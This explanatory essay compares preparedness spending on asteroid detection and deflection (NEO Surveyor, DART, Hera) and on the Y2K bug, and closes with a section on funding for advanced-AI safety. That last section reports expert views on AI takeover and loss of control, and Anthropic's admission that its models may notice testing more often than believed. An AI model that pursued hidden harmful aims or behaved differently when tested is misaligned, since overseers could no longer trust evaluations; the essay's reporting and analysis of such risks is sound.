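Smaller asteroids are much fainter and there are far more of them. Astronomers had found about 24 percent of those at least 140 metres wide by September 2014, about 40 percent by January 2019 and about 45 percent by April 2025. These figures suggest that progress slowed from nearly four percentage points a year to less than one. Some of the slowdown may come from revisions to the estimated total, but some is real, because the asteroids that are easiest to see are found first. NASA's planetary defence budget was at its highest in the years of the slowdown, but most of the new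 money went to DART, which could not search for asteroids.

At the average rate since 2014, about two percentage points a year, NASA would reach its 90 percent target in the late 2040s. At the recent rate, it would take more than fifty years. In January 2020 Kelly Fast, who managed the search, estimated that it would take thirty years or more without a new telescope. The number of known near-Earth asteroids of all sizes passed 40,000 in November 2025, but most new discoveries are too small to count towards the target.

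NEO Surveyor should speed this up because it is an infrared telescope and can detect the dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes easily miss. Mainzer told the House hearing that these make up 35 to 40 percent of near-Earth objects. NEO Surveyor will also look closer to the Sun than observers on the ground can. The Japanese space news site sorae (*小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む*, 2026) explains that the asteroids most likely to hit Earth have orbits like Earth's and tend to appear in that direction. To find them, the telescope will point as close as 45 degrees to the Sun, behind a six-metre-long sunshade that also carries its solar cells.

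The telescope still won't detect an asteroid coming from the direction of the Sun, as the one at Chelyabinsk did. NASA requires it to find two-thirds of the dangerous objects over 140 metres within five years, and hopes to reach 90 percent within ten to twelve years with help from telescopes on the ground. The target set for 2020 would then be met between 2037 and 2040.

Even after adjusting for inflation, NEO Surveyor will cost more than twice as much as the most expensive search that NASA's 2003 team considered. Using the same assumptions, a $400 million search would pay for itself in about three years and NEO Surveyor in about ten, or longer in practice because earlier searches have already removed part of the risk. The orbit of an asteroid stays useful for decades once astronomers have calculated it, so the telescope probably still passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, though by a much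 smaller margin than its early supporters claimed.

### Moving an asteroid

Finding a dangerous asteroid is of limited use if nobody can stop it. DART tested the simplest method, which is to crash a spacecraft into a threatening asteroid at high speed, long before it would reach Earth. Its target was Dimorphos, an asteroid about 151 metres wide that circles a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The pair suited the test because telescopes on Earth could time Dimorphos's orbits around Didymos and soon detect a change. The change in an asteroid's path around the Sun would have been too small to measure quickly.

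DART struck Dimorphos on 26 September 2022 at about 23,000 kilometres an hour. Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos. NASA had decided beforehand that the test would succeed if it shortened the orbit by at least 73 seconds (Starr, 2026, *First Close-Up Images of Asteroid Struck by NASA Reveal a Giant Crater*). *The ESA Hera Mission* (Michel, Küppers and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the orbit became 33 minutes shorter, about 27 times the minimum. Because NASA set the 73 seconds as a threshold for success and not as a prediction, that margin doesn't show how far the result exceeded expectations.

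The change in speed was tiny. For a small push along a nearly circular orbit, the two are related like this:

change in period ÷ period ≈ 3 × (change in speed ÷ speed)

DART's impact cut the time Dimorphos takes to orbit Didymos by 33 minutes out of 715, or 4.6 percent, which means it changed the asteroid's speed by about 1.5 percent. Dimorphos was orbiting at only about 17 centimetres a second, so the change was about 2.7 millimetres a second.

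A change like that matters if it has time to add up. When a spacecraft nudges an asteroid along its path around the Sun, the asteroid takes slightly more or less time over each lap, and it drifts away from its old position about three times as fast as the change in speed alone would suggest:

distance moved ≈ 3 × 2.7 millimetres a second × time

After ten years this comes to about 2,600 kilometres. An asteroid heading for the centre of the Earth has to move by at least the Earth's radius, 6,400 kilometres, so a single blow like DART's would have to land about 25 years in advance. A smaller asteroid is much easier to move. One 60 metres wide, like 2024 YR4, has about a sixteenth of the mass, and the same blow would need to land less than two years before the impact. (These are rough figures. They ignore the pull of Earth's gravity and assume that the smaller asteroid would respond in the same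 way.)

So the test supports the case for the telescope. A larger spacecraft, or several, could shorten the 25 years, but the method would still work on an asteroid the size of Dimorphos only if astronomers found it decades ahead. They have so far found fewer than half of the asteroids that large.

### What Hera found

The impact also threw out a great deal of rock, which gave the asteroid an extra push, like the exhaust of a rocket. The size of that push depends on what the asteroid is made of. Dimorphos is a rubble pile, a loose heap of rocks held together by its own weak gravity. Engineers can't safely predict what the same impact would do to another asteroid until they understand what it did to this one. A small Italian spacecraft flew past to photograph the damage, but the cloud of debris blocked its view.

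The European Space Agency (ESA) therefore sent the Hera spacecraft, which left Earth in October 2024 and reached the asteroids in early November 2026. ESA says in *Destination in sight* (2026) that it aims to turn DART from a single experiment into a technique that engineers understand and might be able to repeat.

The first close-up pictures came out on 25 November. Simulations published in 2024 had suggested that DART might have reshaped the whole asteroid without leaving a distinct crater. Other scientists expected a crater, or little change. Patrick Michel, who leads the mission's science team, said that "the answer turns out to be all three at once". According to ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026), DART left a crater the size of a sports stadium, which stretches across the full width of the asteroid and has flattened one side. Elsewhere the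 surface has changed so little that scientists can recognise individual boulders from the pictures DART took just before it hit.

The team was also surprised to find Dimorphos tumbling. It used to keep the same face towards Didymos, as the Moon does with Earth. Another surprise was that hundreds of boulders a few metres across are circling the pair, and the team has to allow for them as it brings Hera closer.

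The boulders matter for real deflections because engineers have long worried that hitting an asteroid too hard would break it into many smaller ones still on course. This evidence suggests a blow that moves a rubble pile will also knock pieces off it. The finding is mildly reassuring, because pieces a few metres wide would burn up in the atmosphere and the main body stayed in one piece. But it comes from one asteroid, and solid ones may behave differently. Some officials want a second DART to hit another type, while others would rather try a gentler method, such as parking a heavy spacecraft beside an asteroid so that the spacecraft's gravity slowly pulls it off course.

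Hera's most useful measurements are still to come. It should move in for sharper pictures in December, and in January 2027 it is due to release two small satellites to study the asteroid's interior and the dust around it, according to *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (Greenwood, 2026).

### One full-time official

The NASA Office of Inspector General reported mixed findings in June 2025. It credited NASA with the asteroids it had found, the success of DART, and better arrangements for warning other governments. In 2014 NASA had no official procedure for telling anyone that an asteroid might hit Earth. It now has to notify the White House and Congress when an object more than ten metres wide has at least a 1 percent chance of impact, as it did for 2024 YR4. NASA and the federal disaster agency have also held five impact exercises since 2013. Such preparations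 cost very little compared with a spacecraft, and they are among the measures most likely to help if a small asteroid is found only days or weeks before impact.

In May 2025 the office that runs the programme had one full-time civil servant and a contractor to help. Several other people worked there part-time, together equivalent to about three full-time staff. When the auditors had last looked, in 2014, a single official ran the whole programme. The auditors thought staffing had largely stayed the same since then, even though the budget had more than tripled. NASA's plan gave the office and its partners 42 tasks, but some of the other offices did not know they had any.

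NASA knew about the problem, but two internal reviews in 2023 that reached similar conclusions did not change the office's budget, staff or authority. NASA never released one of the reviews because its writers expected senior managers to resist it, and in March 2025 the agency closed the department that wrote it.

The auditors traced much of this to the distinction that had kept NEOCam out of the Discovery programme. NASA's science directorate exists to explore, while planetary defence is a public service like weather forecasting. Planetary defence has to compete with missions to Mars for money and staff, and most of the managers who decide made their careers in exploration.

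The auditors also warned that the budget would drop steeply after fiscal 2027. Part of that drop is normal, since a telescope costs much less to run than to build, but they were concerned that NASA had nothing planned to follow NEO Surveyor. The National Academies had recommended a mission to practise flying quickly past a newly found asteroid, and other scientists wanted a launch every two years. The auditors thought planetary defence was stuck because NASA's managers would not promise money without a detailed plan, and the office could not write one without knowing how much money it would have.

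### The budget in December 2026

In 2025 the White House proposed much deeper cuts than the auditors had feared. It sought to reduce NASA's science budget, which includes planetary defence, by 47 percent and to cancel a spacecraft that was on its way to study Apophis. Congress refused. The Planetary Society's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026) reports that both houses passed a full budget in January 2026 and that NASA had not shut down any working science mission by the end of 2025. The White House sought deep cuts again for fiscal 2027. Senators again opposed them, and on 12 November the appropriations committee recommended $24.9 billion for the whole agency, according to Smith's *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (2026).

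NEO Surveyor has gone well so far. NASA finished fitting and testing the solar cells on its sunshade in October 2026, and sorae gives the launch date as September 2027 or later, which would be up to nine months ahead of the June 2028 deadline. NASA estimates that designing and building it will cost about $1.36 billion over some seven years, an average of nearly $200 million a year. With the $41 million for the ground-based search, planetary defence must now cost NASA at least $230 million in a typical year.

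Funding from Congress does not guarantee that the work gets done. The Planetary Society calculated in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, September 2026* (2026) that NASA was about to award the fewest research grants in fifteen years, about 15 percent below normal. NASA was spending as much on basic science as before, but in larger grants. The society suspected that the causes were new paperwork rules and the loss of staff who handle grants. NASA pays for much of its asteroid research through competitive grants, and an office with one full-time official has little capacity to make up for delays elsewhere.

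### Europe's share

Europe has spent its money on a few missions and left most of the searching to the United States. Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’* puts the cost of Hera at €360 million and that of DART, the American mission whose crater Hera was sent to inspect, at $330 million. Hera cost a little more at the exchange rate when it was launched, partly because it has to fly alongside the asteroids and study them for months, while DART only had to hit one. China plans a deflection test of its own, and in May 2026 the European and Japanese space agencies agreed to cooperate on a mission to Apophis, an asteroid that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

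## Was the Y2K spending worth it?

The first weeks of 2000 were quiet. They would have been quiet whether programmers had removed a serious danger or the danger had always been small. This ruled out only the gloomiest view, that the danger was enormous and the repairs had come too late.

Most people kept the opinion of Y2K they had held in December 1999. John Koskinen, President Clinton's Y2K coordinator, told the Office of International Information Programs in January 2000 that the smooth date change showed the repairs had worked, not that the problem had been minor. But Quiggin cites a survey of 1,750 computer professionals and consumers in which 63 percent thought Y2K had been mostly hype.

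People usually complain that this preparedness paradox is unfair to those who prepared, but it also protects them. As Quiggin pointed out, managers who had insisted on checking everything could always credit the checking for the lack of serious failures, so nothing that happened on the night could show that they had spent too much.

Hardly anyone tried to find out whether the Y2K spending was worth it. The Australian effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the government's published account was 17 pages long and did not compare the benefits with the cost. The final report of Koskinen's council was about 30 pages long and mostly described what the council had done. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that there was still almost no peer-reviewed research on the question and that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

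### The rival verdicts

On 29 February 2000, the day it disbanded, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the effort had been justified and the spending necessary, because the evidence its members heard in 1998 and early 1999 had made the risks of doing less look too grave. That is a fair judgement of the decision, but the committee did not estimate how much damage the repairs had prevented, or ask whether half the money would have prevented just as much. Its members had also spent nearly two years urging people to act.

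Martyn Thomas defended the spending by pointing to the repairs. He said programmers found and corrected thousands of errors during the 1990s, besides famous ones like the fault in the Rapier missile. The work for General Motors in Europe alone needed so many consultants that his firm hired an aircraft hangar to hold them. This is good evidence that date errors were common, especially in business software. It is weaker evidence that the spending was worthwhile, because a repair is worth only as much as the harm it prevents, and some of these failures would have taken someone only an afternoon to deal with.

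Soon after the New Year, the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated how much of the Y2K spending had been wasted. Computerworld's *Did IS Spend Too Much on Y2K Bug Fix?* gave the breakdown.

| Overspending on | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Extra staff over the New Year | $2.7 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Contingency planning | $8.6 billion | $19.9 billion |
| Repairs | $20–30 billion | $40–50 billion |
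| Total | $31–41 billion | $66–76 billion |

John Gantz, who led the analysis, called the excess spending on repairs a "hype tax" and blamed politicians, the media and consultants. His firm put the excess at about $70 billion and total spending at $134 billion in the United States and $320 billion worldwide, so by its estimate between a fifth and a third of the money was wasted and the rest was not. Computerworld reported the figures without the method behind them, so they are best read as an informed guess.

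Quiggin reached the harshest verdict, concluding that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, though he accepted that the repairs had prevented some fairly minor problems and brought some incidental benefits. He favoured fixing systems only when they failed, except for critical ones that had to run without a break, such as an aeroplane's navigation computer. It counts in his favour that he had published this opinion in 1999, when events could still have proved him wrong. However, he never estimated how much was wasted, and his case rests mainly on the places that did little to prepare and came to no harm.

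### What broke

Many computers failed in January 2000, mostly in small ways. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250, as though a film had been kept for a hundred years. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear for trial in January 1900. In Delaware, 800 slot machines shut down. The Senate committee listed faults like these from dozens of countries, but warned that it had not been able to verify each one or prove that the date had caused it.

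Some failures were more serious. The Pentagon lost the ability to process data from one of its satellite intelligence systems, and GAO reported that it took until 3 January to restore it fully. Warning systems for wind shear, a sudden change of wind that can bring down an aircraft, stopped working for about two hours at eight American sites, but the weather was calm enough for this not to matter. By mid-February, doctors and hospitals had submitted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099, most of them because 872 providers and billing firms had old software. The claims contractors sent them back.

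Outside the United States, an oil pumping station in Turkey shut down and cut off supplies to Istanbul. A computer fault at a Ukrainian nuclear plant reduced its output by 45 percent, and 8,900 people in the far east of Russia lost their heating when a boiler pump failed. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but that figure is probably wrong or counts something much milder than shutdowns. His source was a news story that its publisher has since removed, and the committee's list shows only minor faults in non-safety systems at most of the plants in those countries.

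The most harmful failure was in PathLAN, a computer system that nine British hospitals used to identify pregnant women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The risk depends heavily on the mother's age, and in January 2000, after ten years of working perfectly, the system began calculating ages wrongly. More than 150 women received wrong results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw an unusual number of babies with the condition.

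Any total of the damage from Y2K has to include the failures that repairs caused. According to Thomas, the Pentagon broke its satellite system with a faulty fix, lost all the data for two and a half hours and then received only a little for several days. In Milwaukee, a telephone company updated its software for 2000 and printed a directory so full of errors that it had to reprint the government listings and deliver them by hand. An Australian utility that had replaced its systems badly could no longer collect payments or send accurate bills. It ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

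The months after 1 January 2000 were also quiet, which is more informative than the quiet night itself. Quiggin reports Gartner's forecast that only 10 percent of failures would come on 1 January and 55 percent over the rest of 2000. Many organisations had got through the night on temporary fixes and extra staff, so a serious underlying problem should have appeared over the following months. In Louisiana, a computer that checked patients' eligibility for Medicaid did not accept 29 February as a date and stopped for about ten hours. Little else of note happened, although companies had no reason to publicise small faults. Koskinen's council stayed open to watch for leap-year trouble and closed at the end of March, according to Nextgov.

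### The countries that did less

In November 1999 a British business group, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. The American government sent non-essential embassy staff home from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator had predicted disruption so bad that the government would have to declare martial law.

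None of this proved necessary, which puzzled the people who had expected trouble. In *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley in an international Y2K group, admitted that the question was "plaguing all of us". The Senate committee listed what went wrong in the four countries that people cite most often.

| Country | Reported failures |
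|---|---|
| Italy | Court computers failed in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari erased its 1999 data, and 20 small towns had various problems |
| Spain | Faults in non-critical computers at two nuclear power stations |
| Russia | Lost heating in the far east, telephone failures in two areas, faults in a nuclear plant's management system |
| South Korea | Lost heating in apartment blocks, faults in hotel bookings, hospital registration and an aluminium plant |

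These countries did make some preparations. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head thought only 15 percent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Yet IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion on the problem that year. To compare countries of different sizes, the International Y2K Cooperation Center divided spending by the number of telephone lines, a rough stand-in for the number of computers. This gave about $195 per line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela.

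The centre used such figures to argue that spending had differed less than critics supposed, but the argument is weak. The index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria across the 50 countries it covered, and it counted only one year. IDC's total for the United States implies that Americans had done about three-quarters of their spending by the end of 1998, while late starters had done very little. Over the whole period, Italy probably spent well under half as much per line as the United States.

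The committee found the calm abroad "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. The simplest is that other countries depended less on computers. This may be true of very poor countries, although even the Gambia reported failures in its transport, tax and treasury systems, along with power cuts of unstated cause. It is a poor explanation for Italy, and Quiggin called it absurd because computers were everywhere there, even if there were fewer than in America. He added that a less advanced country ought to have had more trouble, since it would be running more old mainframes and programs from the 1970s.

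Late repairs explain much more. Koskinen recalled that about 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998, and that probably half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. In June 1999 more than 170 sent delegates, and nearly all had a serious national programme. By then they could use the tools and test results that the early starters had paid for.

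Quiggin had two objections to the idea that countries such as Italy avoided trouble by borrowing other people's results. First, borrowing could not have worked if every device really needed checking, as the official account held. Second, if borrowing did work, Australia should have done the same. The first is a good argument against the official account, but it does not refute the borrowing explanation, because in practice one careful test could settle the matter for every device of the same type. The second is only partly right, because somebody had to go first, and the countries with the most old software had little choice, since large repairs took years. But Australia could certainly have waited for others to test the lifts and fax machines.

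Some organisations avoided repairs by setting their clocks back. A factory could run its machines through 2000 as though it were 1972, a year with the same number of days and the same weekdays. The committee thought that most fixes outside the United States worked this way. That is a convincing explanation for isolated equipment such as pumps and heating controls, but it can't explain how banks and payroll offices got through, because they have to exchange true dates with other people. American firms could have used the same trick for many embedded systems and saved the price of a replacement.

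Multinational companies also helped by repairing their own foreign plants and putting pressure on local suppliers and utilities. More important, a handful of mostly American firms wrote the software that much of the world used. Rankin (2000), in *Y2K*, a newspaper-style column written in the first week of January, argued that many fixes made in America were worldwide fixes and that Italy had escaped trouble thanks to American efforts. The Conversation made the same argument about South Korea, Russia and small businesses.

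There is some direct evidence for this, because not everybody installed the fixes. Shops that had ignored a free upgrade to a card-payment program called CyberCash charged some customers repeatedly for the same purchase. A small trucking firm in Portland could not open its accounts because it had not updated its accounting software. In Kazakhstan, the air conditioning and lifts failed in some government buildings because nobody had installed the manufacturer's upgrades. These cases are about as close as anyone will get to a controlled experiment, since the same product worked in one place and failed in another. They show that the suppliers' fixes prevented real failures, but also that most of those failures were only a nuisance. They are not evidence about programs that an Italian bank or ministry had written for itself.

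The committee's explanation that manual controls and extra staff helped on New Year's Eve is stranger. These measures may well have let operators deal with faults before the public noticed, but that amounts to fix on failure with repair staff already on site, so any success would be evidence for Quiggin's policy.

The remaining possibility is that many failures went unreported. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's website, 32 countries, including Britain, Australia, Germany and Canada, listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many. Companies had even less reason to report failures. Before the date change, more than 70 percent of firms in American surveys said they had already had a Y2K failure, but the public had heard of almost none of these failures. So there were surely many more faults than were listed. But nobody can hide a national blackout or a closed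 banking system, and a failure that no customer noticed can't usually have done much damage. The exceptions are errors like the one in PathLAN, which nobody would have reported because nobody knew of them.

The comparison with Italy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. By Quiggin's own account, Italy repaired only its critical systems, which is close to the policy he recommended, and most Y2K campaigners thought it had not done enough even on those. No industrial country skipped repairs entirely, so nobody knows what would have happened if one had. Italy's experience does suggest that a country could leave most of its less important systems alone.

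Italy's spending also allows a rough check on IDC's estimate. At the Italian rate per telephone line, Americans would have spent about $17 billion in 1999 instead of $34 billion, and the gap over the whole decade was probably wider. This suggests that the waste was at least the quarter or so that IDC estimated and may have been half or more. The calculation assumes that Italy was not just lucky and that a country with more computers could safely have spent as little per line.

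### Small firms and schools

Officials had worried for two years about the more than 23 million small businesses in the United States. Most came through without trouble, and so did the schools that had done little to prepare. Koskinen's council explained that firms tend not to report problems they fix quickly. Quiggin took this as an admission that fix on failure had worked for small businesses, and it is hard to read it any other way.

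These firms did have failures. In France, more than 15 percent of small businesses had problems with their accounting, personnel or production systems. Surveys in Britain found computer failures at about 5 percent of private firms. Even a large failure could be brief. The chocolate maker Godiva lost all its systems, including the tills in its New York shop, but had them working again within three hours.

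Small firms could wait partly because large ones had not. A shopkeeper with a broken till could write receipts by hand for a day, as long as the bank, the telephone company and the card network were working. Those organisations could not have waited in the same way. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that many people had fixed their systems at the last moment and got through well, but that this was impossible for big banks, which had millions of lines of code and had worked together on them for several years. The experience of small firms is therefore a sound guide for other small firms but not for banks.

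### What people could have known in 1998

A decision can be sensible even if it proves unnecessary, like buying fire insurance for a house that never burns. People setting budgets in 1997 and 1998 did not know that embedded chips would rarely fail, or that repair tools would become so cheap. In *The Interview*, Koskinen recalled that when he took the job in early 1998, the consensus was that the federal government would never finish in time. A year later, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) still lacked the data for a forecast.

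Rankin made the insurance argument most directly. By December 1999 he put the chance of a major failure at no more than one in 20. He argued that nobody should have been surprised when it did not happen, and that it was still normal to prepare for it. He was right about the surprise, but insurance is worth buying only at the right price. At one chance in 20, spending $100 billion makes sense on average only if the disaster would have cost more than $2 trillion, about a fifth of what the American economy produced in a year.

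But Rankin's figure was the chance that remained after nearly all the repairs, while people in 1998 had to judge the chance without them. If they thought it was one in four, the same $100 billion was worth spending to prevent a loss of $400 billion, or about 4 percent of a year's output. Plenty of well-informed people would have accepted those odds in 1998, and that was reasonable given what they knew. The same spending was harder to defend in the second half of 1999, because by then early failures had been mild and tests of embedded chips were reassuring.

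The US Air Force is an example of why people kept spending. Its senior officers decided to accept no risk at all. The National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk* (ICT is information and communication technology) draws on interviews with people who did the work there. Staff at one wing spent months on inventories that included finding out whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was ready for 2000, and others answered questions about refrigerators and lawn sprinklers. One person said, "I wasted 10 months of my life." Another, a manager, spent days answering the Pentagon's questions about the least important class of systems, whose users told him they would use pencil and paper if the systems broke.

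One Air Force agency reported that the Y2K programme changed up to half of the items on the list of computer equipment, but only 2 to 5 percent of ordinary equipment such as generators and alarms. The checks on computers were worthwhile, and so was some of the suspicion about software that was supposedly ready, since a test at an air base in Mississippi found date errors in it. The checks on nearly everything else were poor value.

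Computer specialists in the Air Force dealt with failures every day and thought a small risk of another was normal, but a failure that everyone had predicted could end a general's career. The service had also promised "due diligence", a legal phrase that nobody defined, and staff took it to mean that they had to try everything. One software manager set up a board to judge which programs needed attention. He recalled that his superiors "basically said 'Any risk at all, forget it'".

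This closely fits Quiggin's explanation of the overspending. Sceptics would gain little personally if they were right and saved their organisation money, but would be blamed if they were wrong. Society needed more people to question the programme, but individuals had little reason to do so. Quiggin suggested appointing official sceptics, like the "devil's advocate" who used to argue against proposed saints for the Catholic Church. He thought this might have reduced the overspending, but doubted that it would have prevented it.

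He was less convincing on why some countries spent so much more than others. He thought the scare was confined to English-speaking countries, which shared news and often settled blame through lawsuits. But Sweden, which is neither English-speaking nor prone to lawsuits, spent more per telephone line than any other country on the index. Heavy dependence on computers is probably a better explanation, and managers who fear blame exist everywhere.

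### Selling the fear

Consultants made the problem of blame worse by reassuring nervous managers with an outside opinion. Computerworld quoted an anonymous computer manager whose senior colleagues had been "buying heavily" into hysteria under the influence of a top consulting firm. When he told them they were overspending, they reprimanded him, and he went back to writing contingency plans and further plans in case those failed. Quiggin recalled small business owners who were told to pay an instant expert or face collapse, and he thought Y2K was a hoax from their point of view.

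Thomas, who had sold such services himself, described a subtler form of overselling, in which suppliers and consultants often recommended replacing a system that could have been repaired, because replacement was more profitable. Customers then asked for new features, the projects ran late, and managers cut testing short to meet the fixed deadline. The new system therefore cost more and was more likely to fail. Component makers had a similar conflict of interest, since a customer who learned that an old product was not ready for 2000 would probably buy a new one.

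The overselling may have helped. Gary McGraw, a computer security specialist, asked in Computerworld whether the necessary work would have been done without the hype. The question is fair, because managers had ignored calm warnings for twenty years. But alarm is hard to confine to the systems that need repair. Companies fixed their payroll systems because of it, but airmen also inspected refrigerators.

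### Benefits that faded

Defenders of the spending often point to its other benefits. Before Y2K, the Defense Department did not know how many critical computer systems it had. Many companies made their first full inventory, wrote down how their old programs worked and scrapped duplicates. The US Postal Service completely rebuilt its computer systems. One Air Force wing used the opportunity to replace generators dating from 1948.

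Governments also learned to work together in an emergency. Over the New Year, emergency managers in all 50 states were for the first time on duty at once and in direct contact with the federal disaster agency. The International Y2K Cooperation Center took only months to connect national coordinators in more than 170 countries, mostly by e-mail and telephone.

Rankin thought these gains alone made Y2K a good investment. He argued that the bug forced companies to overhaul the world's software, which they would never have paid for otherwise because most of the benefit would go to other people. His argument has some merit, but an organisation can make an inventory for far less than the cost of a Y2K programme, and many of the replacements would have happened within a few years anyway. The work also created a new risk. Outside contractors gained access to systems that only trusted employees had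 used, and GAO criticised the agency that runs air traffic control for letting foreign nationals see highly sensitive ones. The side benefits offset some of the cost of Y2K, but far from all of it.

Much of the gain did not last. The International Y2K Cooperation Center was due to close on 1 March 2000, days after publishing its final report, and Koskinen's council was gone a month later. In September GAO warned the government not to lose momentum and urged it to give computer security the same attention.

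The National Academies found that the Air Force made little formal effort to apply what it had learned from Y2K to protecting its computers from attack, although many of its own managers saw the connection. During Y2K, senior commanders had learned to treat computer failure as a threat to the whole service. Afterwards they handed the protection of vital systems back to the communications staff, who again had to fight for attention. One officer involved called this "a fundamental flaw" in the service's priorities. The new inventory was likely to go out of date quickly unless somebody paid to maintain it.

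Nobody decided to throw these things away, but Y2K money and authority were tied to a date, and once it had passed, no permanent office was responsible for keeping the results. Rankin had hoped that the software beneath modern society was now "more like rock than sand". In 2017, Thomas thought that little had changed, with companies still putting cost and speed ahead of reliability and supply chains more fragile than in 1999.

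### Which systems deserved it

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest, because both would have repaired some systems in advance and left others alone. They disagree about which systems needed early repair, and the failures of 2000 help to show which did.

| Type of system | What the evidence shows | Best policy in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts, payrolls, pensions and benefits | Millions of lines of code, with repairs that took years | Repair in advance |
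| Medical software that calculates from dates | The PathLAN error went unnoticed for months | Repair in advance |
| Controls whose failure could injure people or wreck a plant | Few faults, but some serious ones | Test in advance and repair the few that fail |
| Packaged software for shops and offices | Those who skipped free upgrades had mostly minor trouble | Install the supplier's fix |
| Small firms' accounts, bookings and ticket machines | Failures lasted hours or days | Wait |
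| Cars, refrigerators, fax machines | Almost nothing failed | Ignore |

Programmers who replied to Quiggin's retrospective made the best case for the top of the table. One had worked on a Y2K project for the Australian government and suspected that parts of the welfare system would have crashed or left large numbers of people unpaid, probably for hours or days. Another had written software for medical laboratories, including the kind of system that handled tests for millions of patients in Queensland, and had found faults that would have affected them. Because blood samples don't keep, laboratories would have faced a growing backlog as well as the repairs if many machines had failed together. Both programmers were defending their own work from memory, but their reasoning is sound.

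Quiggin replied that they were confirming his point, since he had always exempted critical systems. He agreed that fixing the satellite navigation system GPS, whose own date counter rolled over in August 1999, had been important. He disagreed about software that calculates tax on investments, because such calculations go wrong all the time for many reasons and people correct them afterwards. The evidence can't settle this disagreement about tax software. A few wrong tax bills are cheap to correct, but nobody knows how well the offices that send them would have coped with millions at once.

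Fix on failure also works only if somebody notices the failure, a condition that Quiggin's rule leaves out. People notice a dead till or a bill for a hundred years' rental, but they can easily miss a slightly wrong estimate of a medical risk. PathLAN did not control anything and did not need to run without a break, so it would not obviously have counted as critical under Quiggin's definition. The opposite policy of fixing systems in advance did not catch the PathLAN fault either. By some estimates Britain spent as much per head on Y2K as the United States, but nine of its hospitals still began 2000 with the fault.

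## Who pays to prepare for advanced AI today

Several governments, foundations and companies are paying to prepare for advanced AI, although the people deciding what to spend disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible, how likely it is, and whether it could come within a year or only after decades. They disagree about more than Y2K managers did and, unlike those managers, don't know when their argument will end.

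### The range of views

Some people fear that criminals or hostile states will use AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Others fear that humans will lose control of systems that pursue aims nobody gave them. Most government spending goes to preventing misuse, although the debate among experts is mostly about loss of control.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, leads more than 100 experts who write the *International AI Safety Report* for some thirty governments. Their first edition, in January 2025, found that some experts thought losing control of AI was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. Experts still disagreed in the second edition, in February 2026. The report calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because governments may waste money if they act early or act too late if they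 wait for proof.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to quantify the disagreement in a 2022 tournament. AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 percent. Spread evenly over the decades, these figures are about 0.4 percent and 0.05 percent every ten years. Optimal safety spending in Jones's model is a few percent of GDP at the higher rate and nothing at the lower one. When the institute checked the shorter-term forecasts in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated the progress of AI, the superforecasters by more. That is a reason to distrust both groups' timing, but it doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

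Some well-informed people are now much more alarmed than either group was. Paul Christiano, who used to lead safety work at the US government's AI testing institute, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause, according to *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development deliberately. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thinks companies and governments can make the risks "very small" if they choose well. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, disagrees. He argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026)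 that this would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China.

The best-known sceptics, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption, which is slow because organisations must change how they work and hospitals or airlines demand proof of safety. Slow adoption would leave time to control AI with ordinary tools such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They also think drastic measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Ben Goertzel, who has worked on human-level AI for decades, calls the claim that building it would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" in *The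 Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026).

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on models staying weak, so rapid progress since 2025 does not refute it. It is least convincing for AI research itself, because AI companies can adopt their own models immediately. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads 26 percent of the company's development work.

### What outside evaluators could establish

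METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests advanced models, has examined Anthropic's account of the danger several times. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic says that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, meaning a model that pursues harmful aims across many situations. If such a model existed, Anthropic says, the company's safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One weakness it lists in its argument is that its models may notice more often than it believes that they are being tested.

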